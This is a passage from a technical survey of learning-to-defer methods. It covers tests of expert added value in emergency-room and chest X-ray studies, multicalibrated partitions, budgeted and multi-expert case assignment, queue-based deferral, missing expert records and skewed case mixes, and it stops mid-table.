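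They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home was an error if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days. Judged by accuracy, the score did better than the doctors:

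| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | At-risk patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors nevertheless passed the test, with a p-value below 0.001. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changed the number of errors in only 44, because a swap has an effect only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission.

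The test needs many pairs because few are informative. With 100 pairs, only six were informative, and the doctors were right in five of them. Six coin tosses give six heads with probability 1/64 and five heads with probability 6/64. If ties count as half, the p-value should be about 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.063, and the random swaps gave 0.061.

Admission may also affect the recorded outcome, since only admitted patients can have an urgent procedure during their stay. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is smaller in these hospitals because a specialist usually decides on the procedure after the emergency doctor has admitted the patient.

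Identical records are too rare to guide decisions about particular kinds of patient. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of these patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. X-rays hardly ever match exactly.

### Groups that no model can split

A coarser group can serve the same purpose if the available models cannot split it usefully. Let F be a class of models, such as eight particular algorithms or all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row. Let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

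$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X), Y \mid X \in S\big)\big| \le \alpha.$$

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. For a yes-or-no model, it equals the share of the group labelled "yes" multiplied by the difference between the outcome rate among those cases and the rate in the whole group. With α = 0.01, if a model labels half the group "yes", the outcome rate in that half can differ from the whole group's by at most two percentage points. If it labels only 2% of the group "yes", the rate among those cases can differ by as much as 50 points, so the definition still allows small subgroups with very different outcome rates.

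A multicalibrated partition divides the inputs into groups that are each α-indistinguishable. Outcome rates can differ widely between groups, for example 5% in one and 90% in another. Once the system knows a case's group, no model in F adds much information about the outcome.

The name comes from multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a fairness requirement. A multicalibrated predictor gives accurate probabilities within each of many groups of people as well as overall. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes an equivalent condition that compares the real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn according to the predicted probabilities. An observer who sees each case's prediction, its outcome and whether it belongs to one of the groups must be unable to tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

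Whether an expert adds information depends on F, the class of models the expert is compared with. If F contains one model, each group consists of the cases to which that model gives the same output. A richer class produces smaller groups, until each contains only identical inputs. An expert who adds information to the predictions of three-question decision trees might therefore add none to those of a large neural network.

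### Finding the groups

With a small number of models, it is enough to group the cases on which every model's output is nearly constant. A group is α-indistinguishable if each model's outputs within it span a range of at most 4α, because a covariance is at most the square root of the product of the two variances, and the variance of Y is at most 1/4. If each model's output is constant within the group, α is zero.

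For an infinite class, Alur and colleagues use a boosting algorithm that Globus-Harris and colleagues published in 2023. Boosting builds a strong predictor out of many simple ones. In outline, it works like this:

1. Start with a rough predictor h and sort the cases into levels by its output, for example in steps of a tenth.
2. Within each level, fit the model from F that best predicts the outcome.
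3. If that model clearly lowers the squared error, use it to update h for the cases in that level, then sort the cases again.
4. Stop when no model gives a worthwhile improvement in any level.

The algorithm's final levels are the groups. If a model's output were still correlated with the outcome within a level, adding a suitable multiple of that output to h would lower the squared error, and the algorithm would not have stopped. When no model can lower the error in any level by α², every level is 2α-indistinguishable. This guarantee holds only if the class of models includes every shifted and rescaled version of each model.

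### How much the expert's answer must add

Once the groups exist, the designer uses past cases in each group to fit a simple predictor of the outcome from the expert's answer M alone. For a new case, the system finds the group and puts the expert's answer into that group's predictor. The case's features only determine which predictor to use. In the Bayes combination of the previous section, by contrast, the classifier's probabilities for each case also enter the final answer.

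The simplest predictor is a straight line, $\gamma_k + \beta_k M$, fitted by linear regression in each group k. Alur and colleagues prove that, for every model f in F,

$$E_k\big[(Y - \gamma_k - \beta_k M)^2\big] + 4 \operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, M)^2 \;\le\; E_k\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] + 2\alpha.$$

The squared error is therefore lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between the outcome and the expert's answer, minus the approximation term 2α. In groups where the expert's answer adds no information, the slope $\beta_k$ is zero and the system predicts the group's average outcome.

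The proof has two steps. The first shows that no model in F can do much better than the group's average. Expanding the squared error of f gives

$$E_k\big[(Y - f)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}_k(Y) + \operatorname{Var}_k(f) - 2\operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, f) + \big(E_k[Y] - E_k[f]\big)^2.$$

The second and fourth terms cannot be negative, and the covariance is at most α, so the error is at least $\operatorname{Var}_k(Y) - 2\alpha$. Always predicting the average gives an error of exactly $\operatorname{Var}_k(Y)$.

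The second step adds the expert's answer. Linear regression on M lowers the error from $\operatorname{Var}_k(Y)$ by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, M)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_k(M)}.$$

The 4 comes from the largest possible value of the denominator, which is 1/4. A number between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so its average squared distance from 1/2 is at most 1/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and no other point gives a smaller average, so the variance is also at most 1/4. Dividing by at most 1/4 multiplies by at least 4. The reduction is exactly four times the squared covariance only when the expert answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and it is larger in every other case.

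Alur and colleagues also use the covariance to test whether any model in F captures everything the expert knows. If the models give yes-or-no answers, and in each group one of them fully explains the link between the expert's answer and the outcome, then the covariance is at most √(α/2) in every group. A larger value proves that no model in F captures everything the expert knows. The test is demanding unless α is very small. At α = 0.01, for example, the covariance must exceed about 0.07.

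### X-rays that every algorithm calls positive

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms from a public competition had classified. The main task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They treated the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared three other radiologists with the algorithms. Over all 500 X-rays, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better.

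The researchers then clustered the X-rays by the eight algorithms' yes-or-no outputs. Every algorithm classified all 148 patients in one cluster as positive, so α is exactly zero there. The outputs vary among the 352 patients in the other cluster, so the argument from constant outputs gives no useful bound for that cluster.

For the 148 patients, the study reports the share of true positives and true negatives that each radiologist identified. The first radiologist found 84.0% of the positives and 42.9% of the negatives, the second 72.6% and 47.6%, and the third 93.4% and 19.0%. Only one division of 148 patients fits all six percentages: 106 with atelectasis and 42 without. For example, 89 of 106 is 84.0% and 18 of 42 is 42.9%. The remaining figures follow from these counts:

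| Reader | Positives found | Negatives found | Accuracy | Atelectasis rate after "positive" | Atelectasis rate after "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 71.6% | 71.6% | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 72.3% | 78.8% | 48.6% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 65.5% | 77.8% | 59.2% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 72.3% | 74.4% | 46.7% |

Alur and colleagues compare the radiologists with the algorithms using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. By this measure, all three radiologists beat all eight algorithms in this group. But an algorithm that gives everyone the same answer scores zero by definition, so any radiologist who does better than chance must beat it. By raw accuracy, two radiologists were ahead by one patient and the third was behind by nine.

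All three radiologists' answers carry information. A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for the first radiologist and about 0.02 for each of the others. It is less clear what the information is. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no side information from meeting the patient. The "truth" was the opinion of other radiologists, who may share reading habits that have little to do with the disease. The algorithms' answers were reduced to yes or no, so the scores behind them might still separate a doubtful positive from a clear one.

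The results were similar for pleural effusion and consolidation, two of the four other conditions tested. For the remaining two, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, there was too little data to tell.

### Information that changes no decision

The first radiologist disagreed with the algorithms on 35 of the 148 patients, and was right about 18 and wrong about 17. Replacing the algorithms with this radiologist therefore gains one correct diagnosis. The second radiologist disagreed on 49 patients and was right about only 20.

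The same answers are more useful as evidence. Before any radiologist reads the scan, the probability of atelectasis is 72%. It rises to 79% if the first radiologist answers "positive" and falls to 49% if the answer is "negative". Using these two probabilities instead of the group's average cuts the squared error by 0.016, from 0.203 to 0.187. The theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 0.012.

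If both kinds of error are equally bad, a more accurate probability only improves the decision when it falls on the other side of 50%. A "negative" from the first radiologist lowers the probability to just below 50%. A "negative" from the second only lowers it to 59%, so the system should still answer "positive" for every patient, whatever that radiologist says.

The result depends on the relative harm of the two errors. If a false alarm were twice as harmful as a missed case, following the first radiologist would reduce total harm across the 148 patients by 2 × 18 − 17 = 19 units. If a missed case were five times as harmful as a false alarm, following the same radiologist would increase total harm by 5 × 17 − 18 = 67 units, and the hospital should ignore the "negative" answers.

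Shah, Mandal and Azhar (November 2026) make this objection to tests that only check for extra information in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They measure how much the system would lose by keeping its original decision after hearing the expert's answer, and call this loss the boundary regret. Its average over the expert's possible answers equals the value of asking. When all errors count equally, this value is V(p) from the previous section.

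The test of the measure used 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and task. For each reader, the majority opinion of the other four radiologists counted as the correct answer. The readers' answers carried plenty of information in every setting, since the amount does not depend on how errors are weighted. The next table shows how often that information mattered, and how much average reward per case the system gained when radiologists reviewed 10% of the cases. A correct answer earns 1, or 5 if it avoids the more serious error.

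| Costs | Probability needed to answer "positive" | Combinations where asking had any value | Gain, cases chosen by value of asking | Gain, cases nearest the threshold | Gain, cases chosen by expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 25 of 25 | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.046 |
| Missed case costs five times more | 1/6 | 25 of 25 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.061 |
| False alarm costs five times more | 5/6 | 7 of 25 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

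Choosing cases by expected information did worse than choosing those nearest the threshold. The gains in the first two rows are large partly because the model was weak, and they would be smaller with a better model. With equal costs, sending a random half of the cases to a radiologist raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Reviewing all of them would have raised it by about 40, so the model alone must have been wrong at least 40% of the time.

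Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, also measure information by its effect on decisions. They compare the best payoff achievable from the model's predictions alone with the best payoff achievable when the human's answers are added. Starting with the human's answers and adding the model's predictions gives the value that the model adds to the human. When nobody can specify the payoffs, they check a family of scoring rules instead. Like boundary regret, the result is an upper bound, because it assumes that someone uses the information perfectly.

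The cases where a person can correct a model may also be few. The 148 X-rays are 30% of the sample, but no radiologist corrected the algorithms on more than 20 of them, or 4% of all 500. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared the language model GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, on tasks from logic puzzles to detecting deception. The model was wrong and the people's majority answer was right on 8.9% of items. Sending only those items to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%, but routing items by confidence raised it to only 69.3%.

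### Escape rooms and emergency rooms

Eight fixed algorithms are a narrow class, so Alur and colleagues also tested an infinite one. They used data from an earlier study in which people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape room, a game where players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each team had succeeded. Some first saw four, eight or twelve examples with the outcome given. The models used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling.

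A predictor built by boosting decision trees up to five questions deep was right on 72.2% of new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Even so, the guesses of all four groups were correlated with the outcome within every level of the predictor's output.

These levels may not have been indistinguishable. On the 860 test photographs, every prediction was either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A calibrated predictor with such extreme outputs would be right at least 90% of the time, so this one had probably overfitted its training data. Trees fitted on fresh data might still find patterns within the levels, and the people may have noticed some of them.

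The 2024 emergency-room study used simpler trees, at most three questions deep, and required at least 50 patients in a level before updating it. The trees could use the Glasgow-Blatchford score as well as the nine facts used to calculate it. Boosting on 2,893 patients produced seven groups, and doctors' decisions remained informative within those groups when tested on 724 held-out patients.

Predicting each group's average gave a squared error of 0.1442, and adding the doctors' decisions lowered it only slightly, to 0.1362. Alur and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence intervals of the two errors overlap widely, but comparing the two predictions patient by patient would be a more sensitive test.

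They also used the groups to design admission policies. For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. This is the cluster rule with a separate penalty for each of the two kinds of error. One policy automated only the highest-risk group, with 7.6% of patients. Doctors already admitted everyone in that group, so automating it did not change the results.

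Another policy consulted doctors in a single group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed it and 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors alone. The 97.4% falls short of the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. The policy is also not much better than admitting everyone with a score above 2, which in the full data admitted 97% of at-risk patients and 57% of the others without consulting a doctor. Because the researchers compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, the best ones probably look better than they would on new patients.

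Doctors may also ignore a risk score for some patients, such as those over 65. A model trained on all patients may then be a poor choice for those on whom doctors still use it. Alur and colleagues show that dividing patients into suitable groups solves this problem if simple rules describe when doctors use the score. Within each group, neither those rules nor their products with the models' outputs should help predict the outcome. Predicting each group's average is then nearly as good as using any model in the class, whichever of the rules a doctor follows. The guarantee is weaker for doctors who rarely use the score.

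### Data, drift and the choice of partition

Richer model classes make the results more convincing but the groups harder to find. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies how many labelled cases multicalibration needs. For a permitted error ε, the minimum is about 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. Earlier methods reached this minimum only with randomised predictors, which could put the same patient in different groups on different occasions. Noarov and Roth reach it with a predictor that always gives the same output for the same input.

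These cases need a true label but no expert's answer. To fit the predictor in each group, the hospital also needs the expert's answers, and the estimate is noisy when the group is small. For example, the third radiologist answered "negative" for only 15 of the 148 patients. If one more of those 15 had had atelectasis, the rate of atelectasis among them would have risen from 47% to 53%, and the best decision would have changed.

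The same data can also support several multicalibrated partitions, and Alur and colleagues give no rule for choosing among them. A hospital could find that its doctors add information in the groups of one partition but add little in the groups of another. It can still check any proposed group by measuring on new cases whether the doctors' answers improve the predictions for that group.

The theory assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones and that predictions do not affect outcomes. A new scanner could let the models distinguish patients they used to confuse, and the hospital would then have to find the groups again and refit the predictor in each one.

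## Limited expert time and missing records of expert decisions

Most methods for learning to defer assume that an expert has answered every training case, has time for every case the rejector sends, and never changes. But a radiologist has read only part of the hospital's archive, works fixed hours, and may leave next year.

### A budget sets the price of a consultation

The optimal rule defers a case when the expert's expected lead over the classifier exceeds the deferral cost γ. If the radiologist has time for only n scans, the hospital should rank the scans by expected lead and work down the list until the time runs out. Let $g_i$ be the lead on scan i, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the system defers it and 0 otherwise. The best choice of at most n scans also maximises

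$$\sum_i (g_i - \lambda)\, d_i$$

for some price λ. The system therefore defers the scans with a lead above λ, which is the old rule with γ set by the budget. In the four-cluster example, the radiologist leads by 15 points in cluster C and by 1 point in B, and trails in A and D:

| Share of scans the radiologist can read | What the system defers | Accuracy | Extra correct answers from 100 more readings |
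|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 87.8% | 15 |
| 10% | Half of C | 89.3% | 15 |
| 20% | All of C | 90.8% | 1 |
| 30% | C and a third of B | 90.9% | 1 |
| 50% | C and B | 91.1% | None |

With a 10% budget, the price is 0.15. All the scans in C tie at that price, so the hospital can pick half of them at random. A manager can see from the last column what more of the radiologist's time would be worth.

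When some scans take longer to read than others, the ranking should use the lead per minute. Expert time is better spent on a four-minute scan with a lead of 8 points (2 per minute) than on a ten-minute scan with a lead of 15 points (1.5 per minute).

### Sharing cases among several experts

When several experts have limited hours, a ranking is not enough to assign cases well. Suppose a senior radiologist would read scan 1 correctly with probability 0.95 and scan 2 with probability 0.90, while a junior radiologist's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. Each can read one scan. Giving scan 1 to the senior radiologist, who is better at it, leaves scan 2 to the junior one, and the expected number of correct readings is 1.55. Swapping the scans raises it to 1.80.

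Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a system called DeCCaF that assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It has a classifier, a second model that estimates how likely each expert is to be right, and a solver that chooses the assignment. If $\hat P_{ij}$ is the estimated chance that decision-maker j (an expert or the classifier) is right on case i, the solver finds

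$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_j \hat P_{ij} A_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i A_{ij} = H_j, \quad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if j receives case i and 0 otherwise, and $H_j$ is the number of cases j can take. Only this last step uses these capacities, so a manager can change them every day without retraining anything.

The second model takes an expert's identity as an input along with the case's features. It can therefore learn from records in which only one member of the team answered each case, and it can apply what it learns about one expert to the others.

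Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately, on all cases. They object to joint training because it lets the classifier specialise in the cases it keeps, and such a classifier will do badly when an expert is absent. The jointly trained classifier in the earlier example with shadows has this weakness.

To handle unequal error costs, the method weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. If a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.057, the weighted classifier rejects an application once the chance of fraud passes about 5.4%. The weighting leads to the right choice on any single case but can produce poor assignments when cases compete for the same expert. The solver adds up weighted probabilities of being right, so a ten-point improvement counts the same on an application with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 2% chance, even though an error on the first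 costs about seven times as much on average.

### Nine simulated fraud analysts

The test used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. An alert model flagged suspicious applications for review, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier each handled about a tenth of the alerts. The analysts' error rates depended on the details of each application. The system had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst.

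The next table gives the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1. One-vs-all adapts Verma and Nalisnick's method to several experts. It fits a separate model to each analyst and sends each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
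|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 repetitions, which is no clear advantage. When false alarms carried such a small penalty, the estimates of which analyst would be right ranked decisions worse than chance.

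DeCCaF differs from one-vs-all in how it models the analysts and how it assigns the alerts, so the table can't show which difference helped. The test also limited the classifier to a tenth of the alerts, although software could process them all. The test therefore measures how well the system distributes work within a team, but gives little evidence of how much human time it could save.

### When cases wait in a queue

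A fixed capacity treats the hundredth case of the day as free and the hundred-and-first as impossible. In practice, one more case makes others wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, lets the cost of deferring depend on the number of cases already waiting. A language model answers questions and can send them to a queue for expert review. If an error costs $c_e$ and the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence is h, the best policy defers when

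$$c_e (1 - h) > M(b),$$

where M(b) is the fee for a review plus all the extra waiting that one more question causes when b are already in the queue.

The paper's experiments charge 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round that a question waits. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. A question that joins b others can then expect to wait (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds. In the final round, when there are no later questions to delay, this gives

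$$M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03 \left( \frac{b + 1}{0.35} - 1 \right).$$

When the queue is empty, the system defers if the model is less than 69% accurate. The threshold drops to 44% with three questions waiting and to 9% with seven. In earlier rounds, the system must also allow for delays to later questions, and the threshold never exceeds 69%.

The system starts with no information about the model's accuracy and can measure it only on the questions it defers. A run of lucky answers at one confidence level could make the system stop deferring there, and it would then get no more data to correct the mistake. The algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the accuracy. This estimate is low for confidence levels with few reviews, so the system keeps deferring questions at those levels until it has enough evidence.

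The tests ran two small language models on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of medical questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%.

Regret is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. On the medical questions, trusting the confidence as given led to 20 to 65 times the regret of a slightly less cautious version of the algorithm, which had the lowest regret in all six tests. On the mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative, trusting it as given was competitive with the original algorithm.

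All of this assumes that the experts are always right, so the rule would overstate the benefit of deferring to a fallible radiologist.

### Training with few expert answers

One remedy for missing expert answers is to predict them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a three-stage method for this that Hemmer and colleagues published in 2023. A model learns from the cases the expert has answered and fills in likely answers for the rest. The completed records then go to an ordinary deferral method.

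The predicted answers contain no new evidence about the expert. Suppose the skin clinic has the doctor's answers on 50 of its 1,000 lesions, about five of them under a nail. The doctor is right on 96% of such lesions and will probably get all five right. But a doctor who was right on only 85%, no better than the classifier, would also get all five right in 44% of samples. If the model's estimate of the doctor's skill on these lesions is wrong, the error carries over into its predicted answers for the other 95 lesions under nails, and the rejector trains on those predictions as if they were the doctor's real answers.

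Nguyen and colleagues (2025) estimate the missing expert answers with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability of each possible missing answer under the current model, and the second refits the model using those probabilities as fractional answers. Suppose a radiologist has read 4 of 10 similar scans and was right on 3. If the initial guess is 50% accuracy, the six unread scans count as 3 correct answers, so the new estimate is (3 + 3)/10 = 60%. At 60%, the unread scans count as 3.6 correct answers, so the next estimate is (3 + 3.6)/10 = 66%. The estimates converge to 75%, the radiologist's accuracy on the four scans actually read.

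So the unread scans don't change the estimate of the radiologist's accuracy, but their known diagnoses can still help train the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also build limits on each expert's workload into the same procedure.

Both approaches can go wrong if the reason an answer is missing is related to the expert's skill. If a radiologist tends to pass difficult scans to a colleague, and the recorded features don't show which scans are difficult, the remaining answers overstate that radiologist's accuracy.

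### Choosing which answers to buy

A hospital that can still collect answers has to decide which ones to pay for. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, address this for training cases whose true labels are already known. The algorithm starts with a large set of candidate routing rules, each of which assigns cases to experts. For each training case it does the following:

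1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Measure how much the remaining rules disagree about that expert's part of the loss on this case, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Ask the expert with a probability equal to the largest disagreement.
4. If the expert answers, save the result with a weight of one divided by the chance of having asked.
5. Discard any rule whose estimated loss is clearly worse than that of the best one.

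With ten experts and a disagreement of 0.2, the chance of asking a particular expert is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so an answer gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The weights make up for the skipped answers, so the estimated loss is correct on average. If some rule in the set is essentially perfect, the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, rather than in direct proportion as it does when every expert is asked about every case.

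DeSalvo and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten datasets with one simulated expert per class, who always recognised that class and guessed on the others. Accuracy was about the same as with full records. The algorithm requested roughly 35% to 40% of the possible expert answers on datasets with two classes, and less than 30% on datasets with more classes.

Much of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per case, which by itself caps the share at 50% with two experts and at 3.8% with 26, the largest number tested. The algorithm was compared only with a method that asks every expert every time, so it is unclear how much better it is than asking one random expert about each case.

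The theory also requires at least one expert to be right on every case, which the simulation guaranteed. And the experts must answer on request during training, which is easier to arrange with paid language models than with radiologists.

### Experts who were not in the training data

When a new radiologist arrives, a rejector trained on the previous one may send the newcomer the wrong scans. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes two methods that adapt to a new expert from a small set of cases the expert has answered. Tailor and colleagues (2024) train the system on a population of experts, so it learns to turn such a set into a deferral policy. Strong and colleagues (2025) build an explicit Bayesian summary of the new expert's performance.

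The average accuracy of other experts can supply imaginary past readings for a new one, like those that filled gaps in the confusion matrix earlier. If radiologists are right 85% of the time on average, the hospital might credit a newcomer with 17 correct readings out of 20. If the newcomer then gets 6 of 10 test scans right, the combined estimate is (17 + 6)/30 = 77%, compared with 60% from the test alone. But if the newcomer trained elsewhere and has unusual weaknesses, the average pulls the estimate away from their true accuracy.

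*No Need for Learning to Defer?* proposes a method that has no trained rejector and uses conformal prediction to build its sets of plausible classes. In the hospital's three-class example, each of 1,000 scans with known diagnoses gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave its true class. For sets that contain the true class 95% of the time, the cutoff is about the 951st smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan with probabilities of 0.75 for tumour, 0.05 for infection and 0.20 for healthy gets the set {tumour, healthy}.

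If the set has more than one class, the system defers to the expert with the highest accuracy on past cases where both the true class and the expert's answer were in the set. Assuming equal numbers of each class, the radiologist whose confusion matrix appeared earlier would be right on 94% of such cases when the set is tumour and healthy, but on only 79% when it is tumour and infection. A colleague who is better at telling tumours from infections would therefore receive the scans whose set contains those two classes. To add a radiologist, the hospital needs only that radiologist's confusion matrix.

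The best accuracies were 99.57% on CIFAR-10H and 99.40% on ImageNet-16H. On both datasets, the system was more accurate than either the classifier alone or the most accurate available person. Each person it consulted received up to 11 times fewer pictures than if it had always asked the most accurate person.

These conditions favored the system. Each CIFAR-10H picture had answers from about 50 people, so the system could nearly always find someone with no recorded errors on the classes in question, whereas a hospital might have only five radiologists. The confusion matrices used all the available answers except those on the picture being tested, and the reported accuracies are for the coverage level that gave the best result.

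The method also shares the weakness of Chow's rule, because it never checks whether the chosen expert is better than the classifier. Its 95% guarantee is an average, so the sets may miss the true class much more often in some clusters than in others.

### Learning while the experts change

Experts also come and go during the day, and their skills change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) updates the deferral rule after every case. The system scores each class and each expert on duty, and usually picks the option with the highest score. It then learns only whether that option was right. To find out about the others, it sometimes picks an option at random and gives the result extra weight.

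They proved that the total excess loss over the best fixed rule of the same kind grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over T cases. The bound on the average excess per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. The proof assumes that a single linear rule can fit the whole sequence about as well as the best rule for each case.

The main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories. Three simulated experts each knew two categories at first and gradually switched to the other two, and their availability also changed. Dang and colleagues report that the experts the system consulted were usually right and that the system's accuracy rose over time. They used a different update step from the one in the proof.

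The random choices would be hard to accept in a hospital, where some of them would give a scan a random diagnosis. Under this test's schedule, the system chose at random half the time for the first 400 articles and about 3% of the time by the end, or for roughly 6,100 articles in all. With all three experts available, four of the seven options are categories, so more than half of the random choices would give an article a random label.

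Alves and colleagues suggest a safer kind of randomness, in which each analyst regularly receives some randomly selected cases. Analysts' answers on these cases show how their skill changes over time. Random selection also makes it fairer to compare analysts, since one who gets all the hardest cases will look worse than colleagues.

An expert with a steady bias may still be worth asking. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study predictions of numbers, such as temperatures, where the system can learn to correct the expert's answer. If h is the model's own forecast and M the expert's, the final forecast is

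$$M + \Delta(M - h),$$

where Δ is a correction learned from past answers. If a forecaster is always two degrees too high, Δ becomes −2 and the forecasts become useful. Early on, however, the correction is poor and the forecaster looks worse than they could be, so the system may stop asking too soon. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain.

On one artificial and three weather datasets, this lowered the sum of errors and fees by 1.7% to 7.3% compared with the best of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. The experts were other models and simulated sensors. The system also receives the true outcome after every forecast, whether or not it asked an expert. A thermometer provides that outcome within a day, but a hospital may never order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looked healthy.

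## How people perform on the cases handed to them

The optimal deferral rule depends on a(x), the expert's chance of being right on a case. Designers usually estimate it from records of people who worked without a rejector and saw an ordinary mix of cases. Once a rejector is in use, people see a different mix and may know that these cases were difficult for a machine. If either change affects their answers, the estimate of a(x) from the old records will be wrong.

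### A skewed mix of cases

A classifier tends to be less sure about classes that were rare in its training data, so it defers a larger share of those cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this for three methods: a threshold on the classifier's confidence, the comparison of confidences, and the realizable-consistent loss of Mozannar and colleagues. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.21% of the training cases showed a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). When the three methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 48.3%, 46% and 38.1% of the pneumothorax cases. The last two methods learn from expert answers as well as labels, but this did little to prevent the skew.

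On three other datasets, they removed training examples of one class and retrained each system, again with a deferral rate of about 10%. The table shows what percentage of the deferred cases belonged to that class before and after the removal:

| Data | Confidence threshold | Comparing confidences | Realizable-consistent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy photographs, two classes | 53.2 → 91.2 | 45.9 → 67.4 | 51.3 → 89.7 |
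| Tweets, three classes | 47.4 → 91.9 | 50.2 → 89.8 | 47.2 → 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10H pictures, ten classes | 6.8 → 27.3 | 6.5 → 33.0 | 5.6 → 29.9 |

The extreme figures arise because the class was scarce in training but still common among the new cases. The shift is less extreme for the X-rays. If 321 of 10,000 new X-rays (3.21%) show a pneumothorax, and the system defers 1,000 X-rays, including 48.3% of those with a pneumothorax, the radiologist receives 155 pneumothorax cases. Their share of the radiologist's work rises from 3% to about 16%, which is a more even mix. Even if the system deferred all 321, they would make up less than a third of the deferred cases. The skew toward pneumothorax could be stronger if the system deferred far fewer X-rays overall.

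### Sorting galaxies with an uneven mix

To see how people respond to such a mix, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had left the browser tab no more than once. Each person sorted 150 photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw 75 of each class, a second saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth galaxies, and a third saw the reverse. All three groups' photographs came from the same pools of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results. Nobody received feedback or was told the mix.

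The groups' accuracies were as follows. The two approximate figures are calculated from the overall accuracies:

| Group | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies | All 150 photographs |
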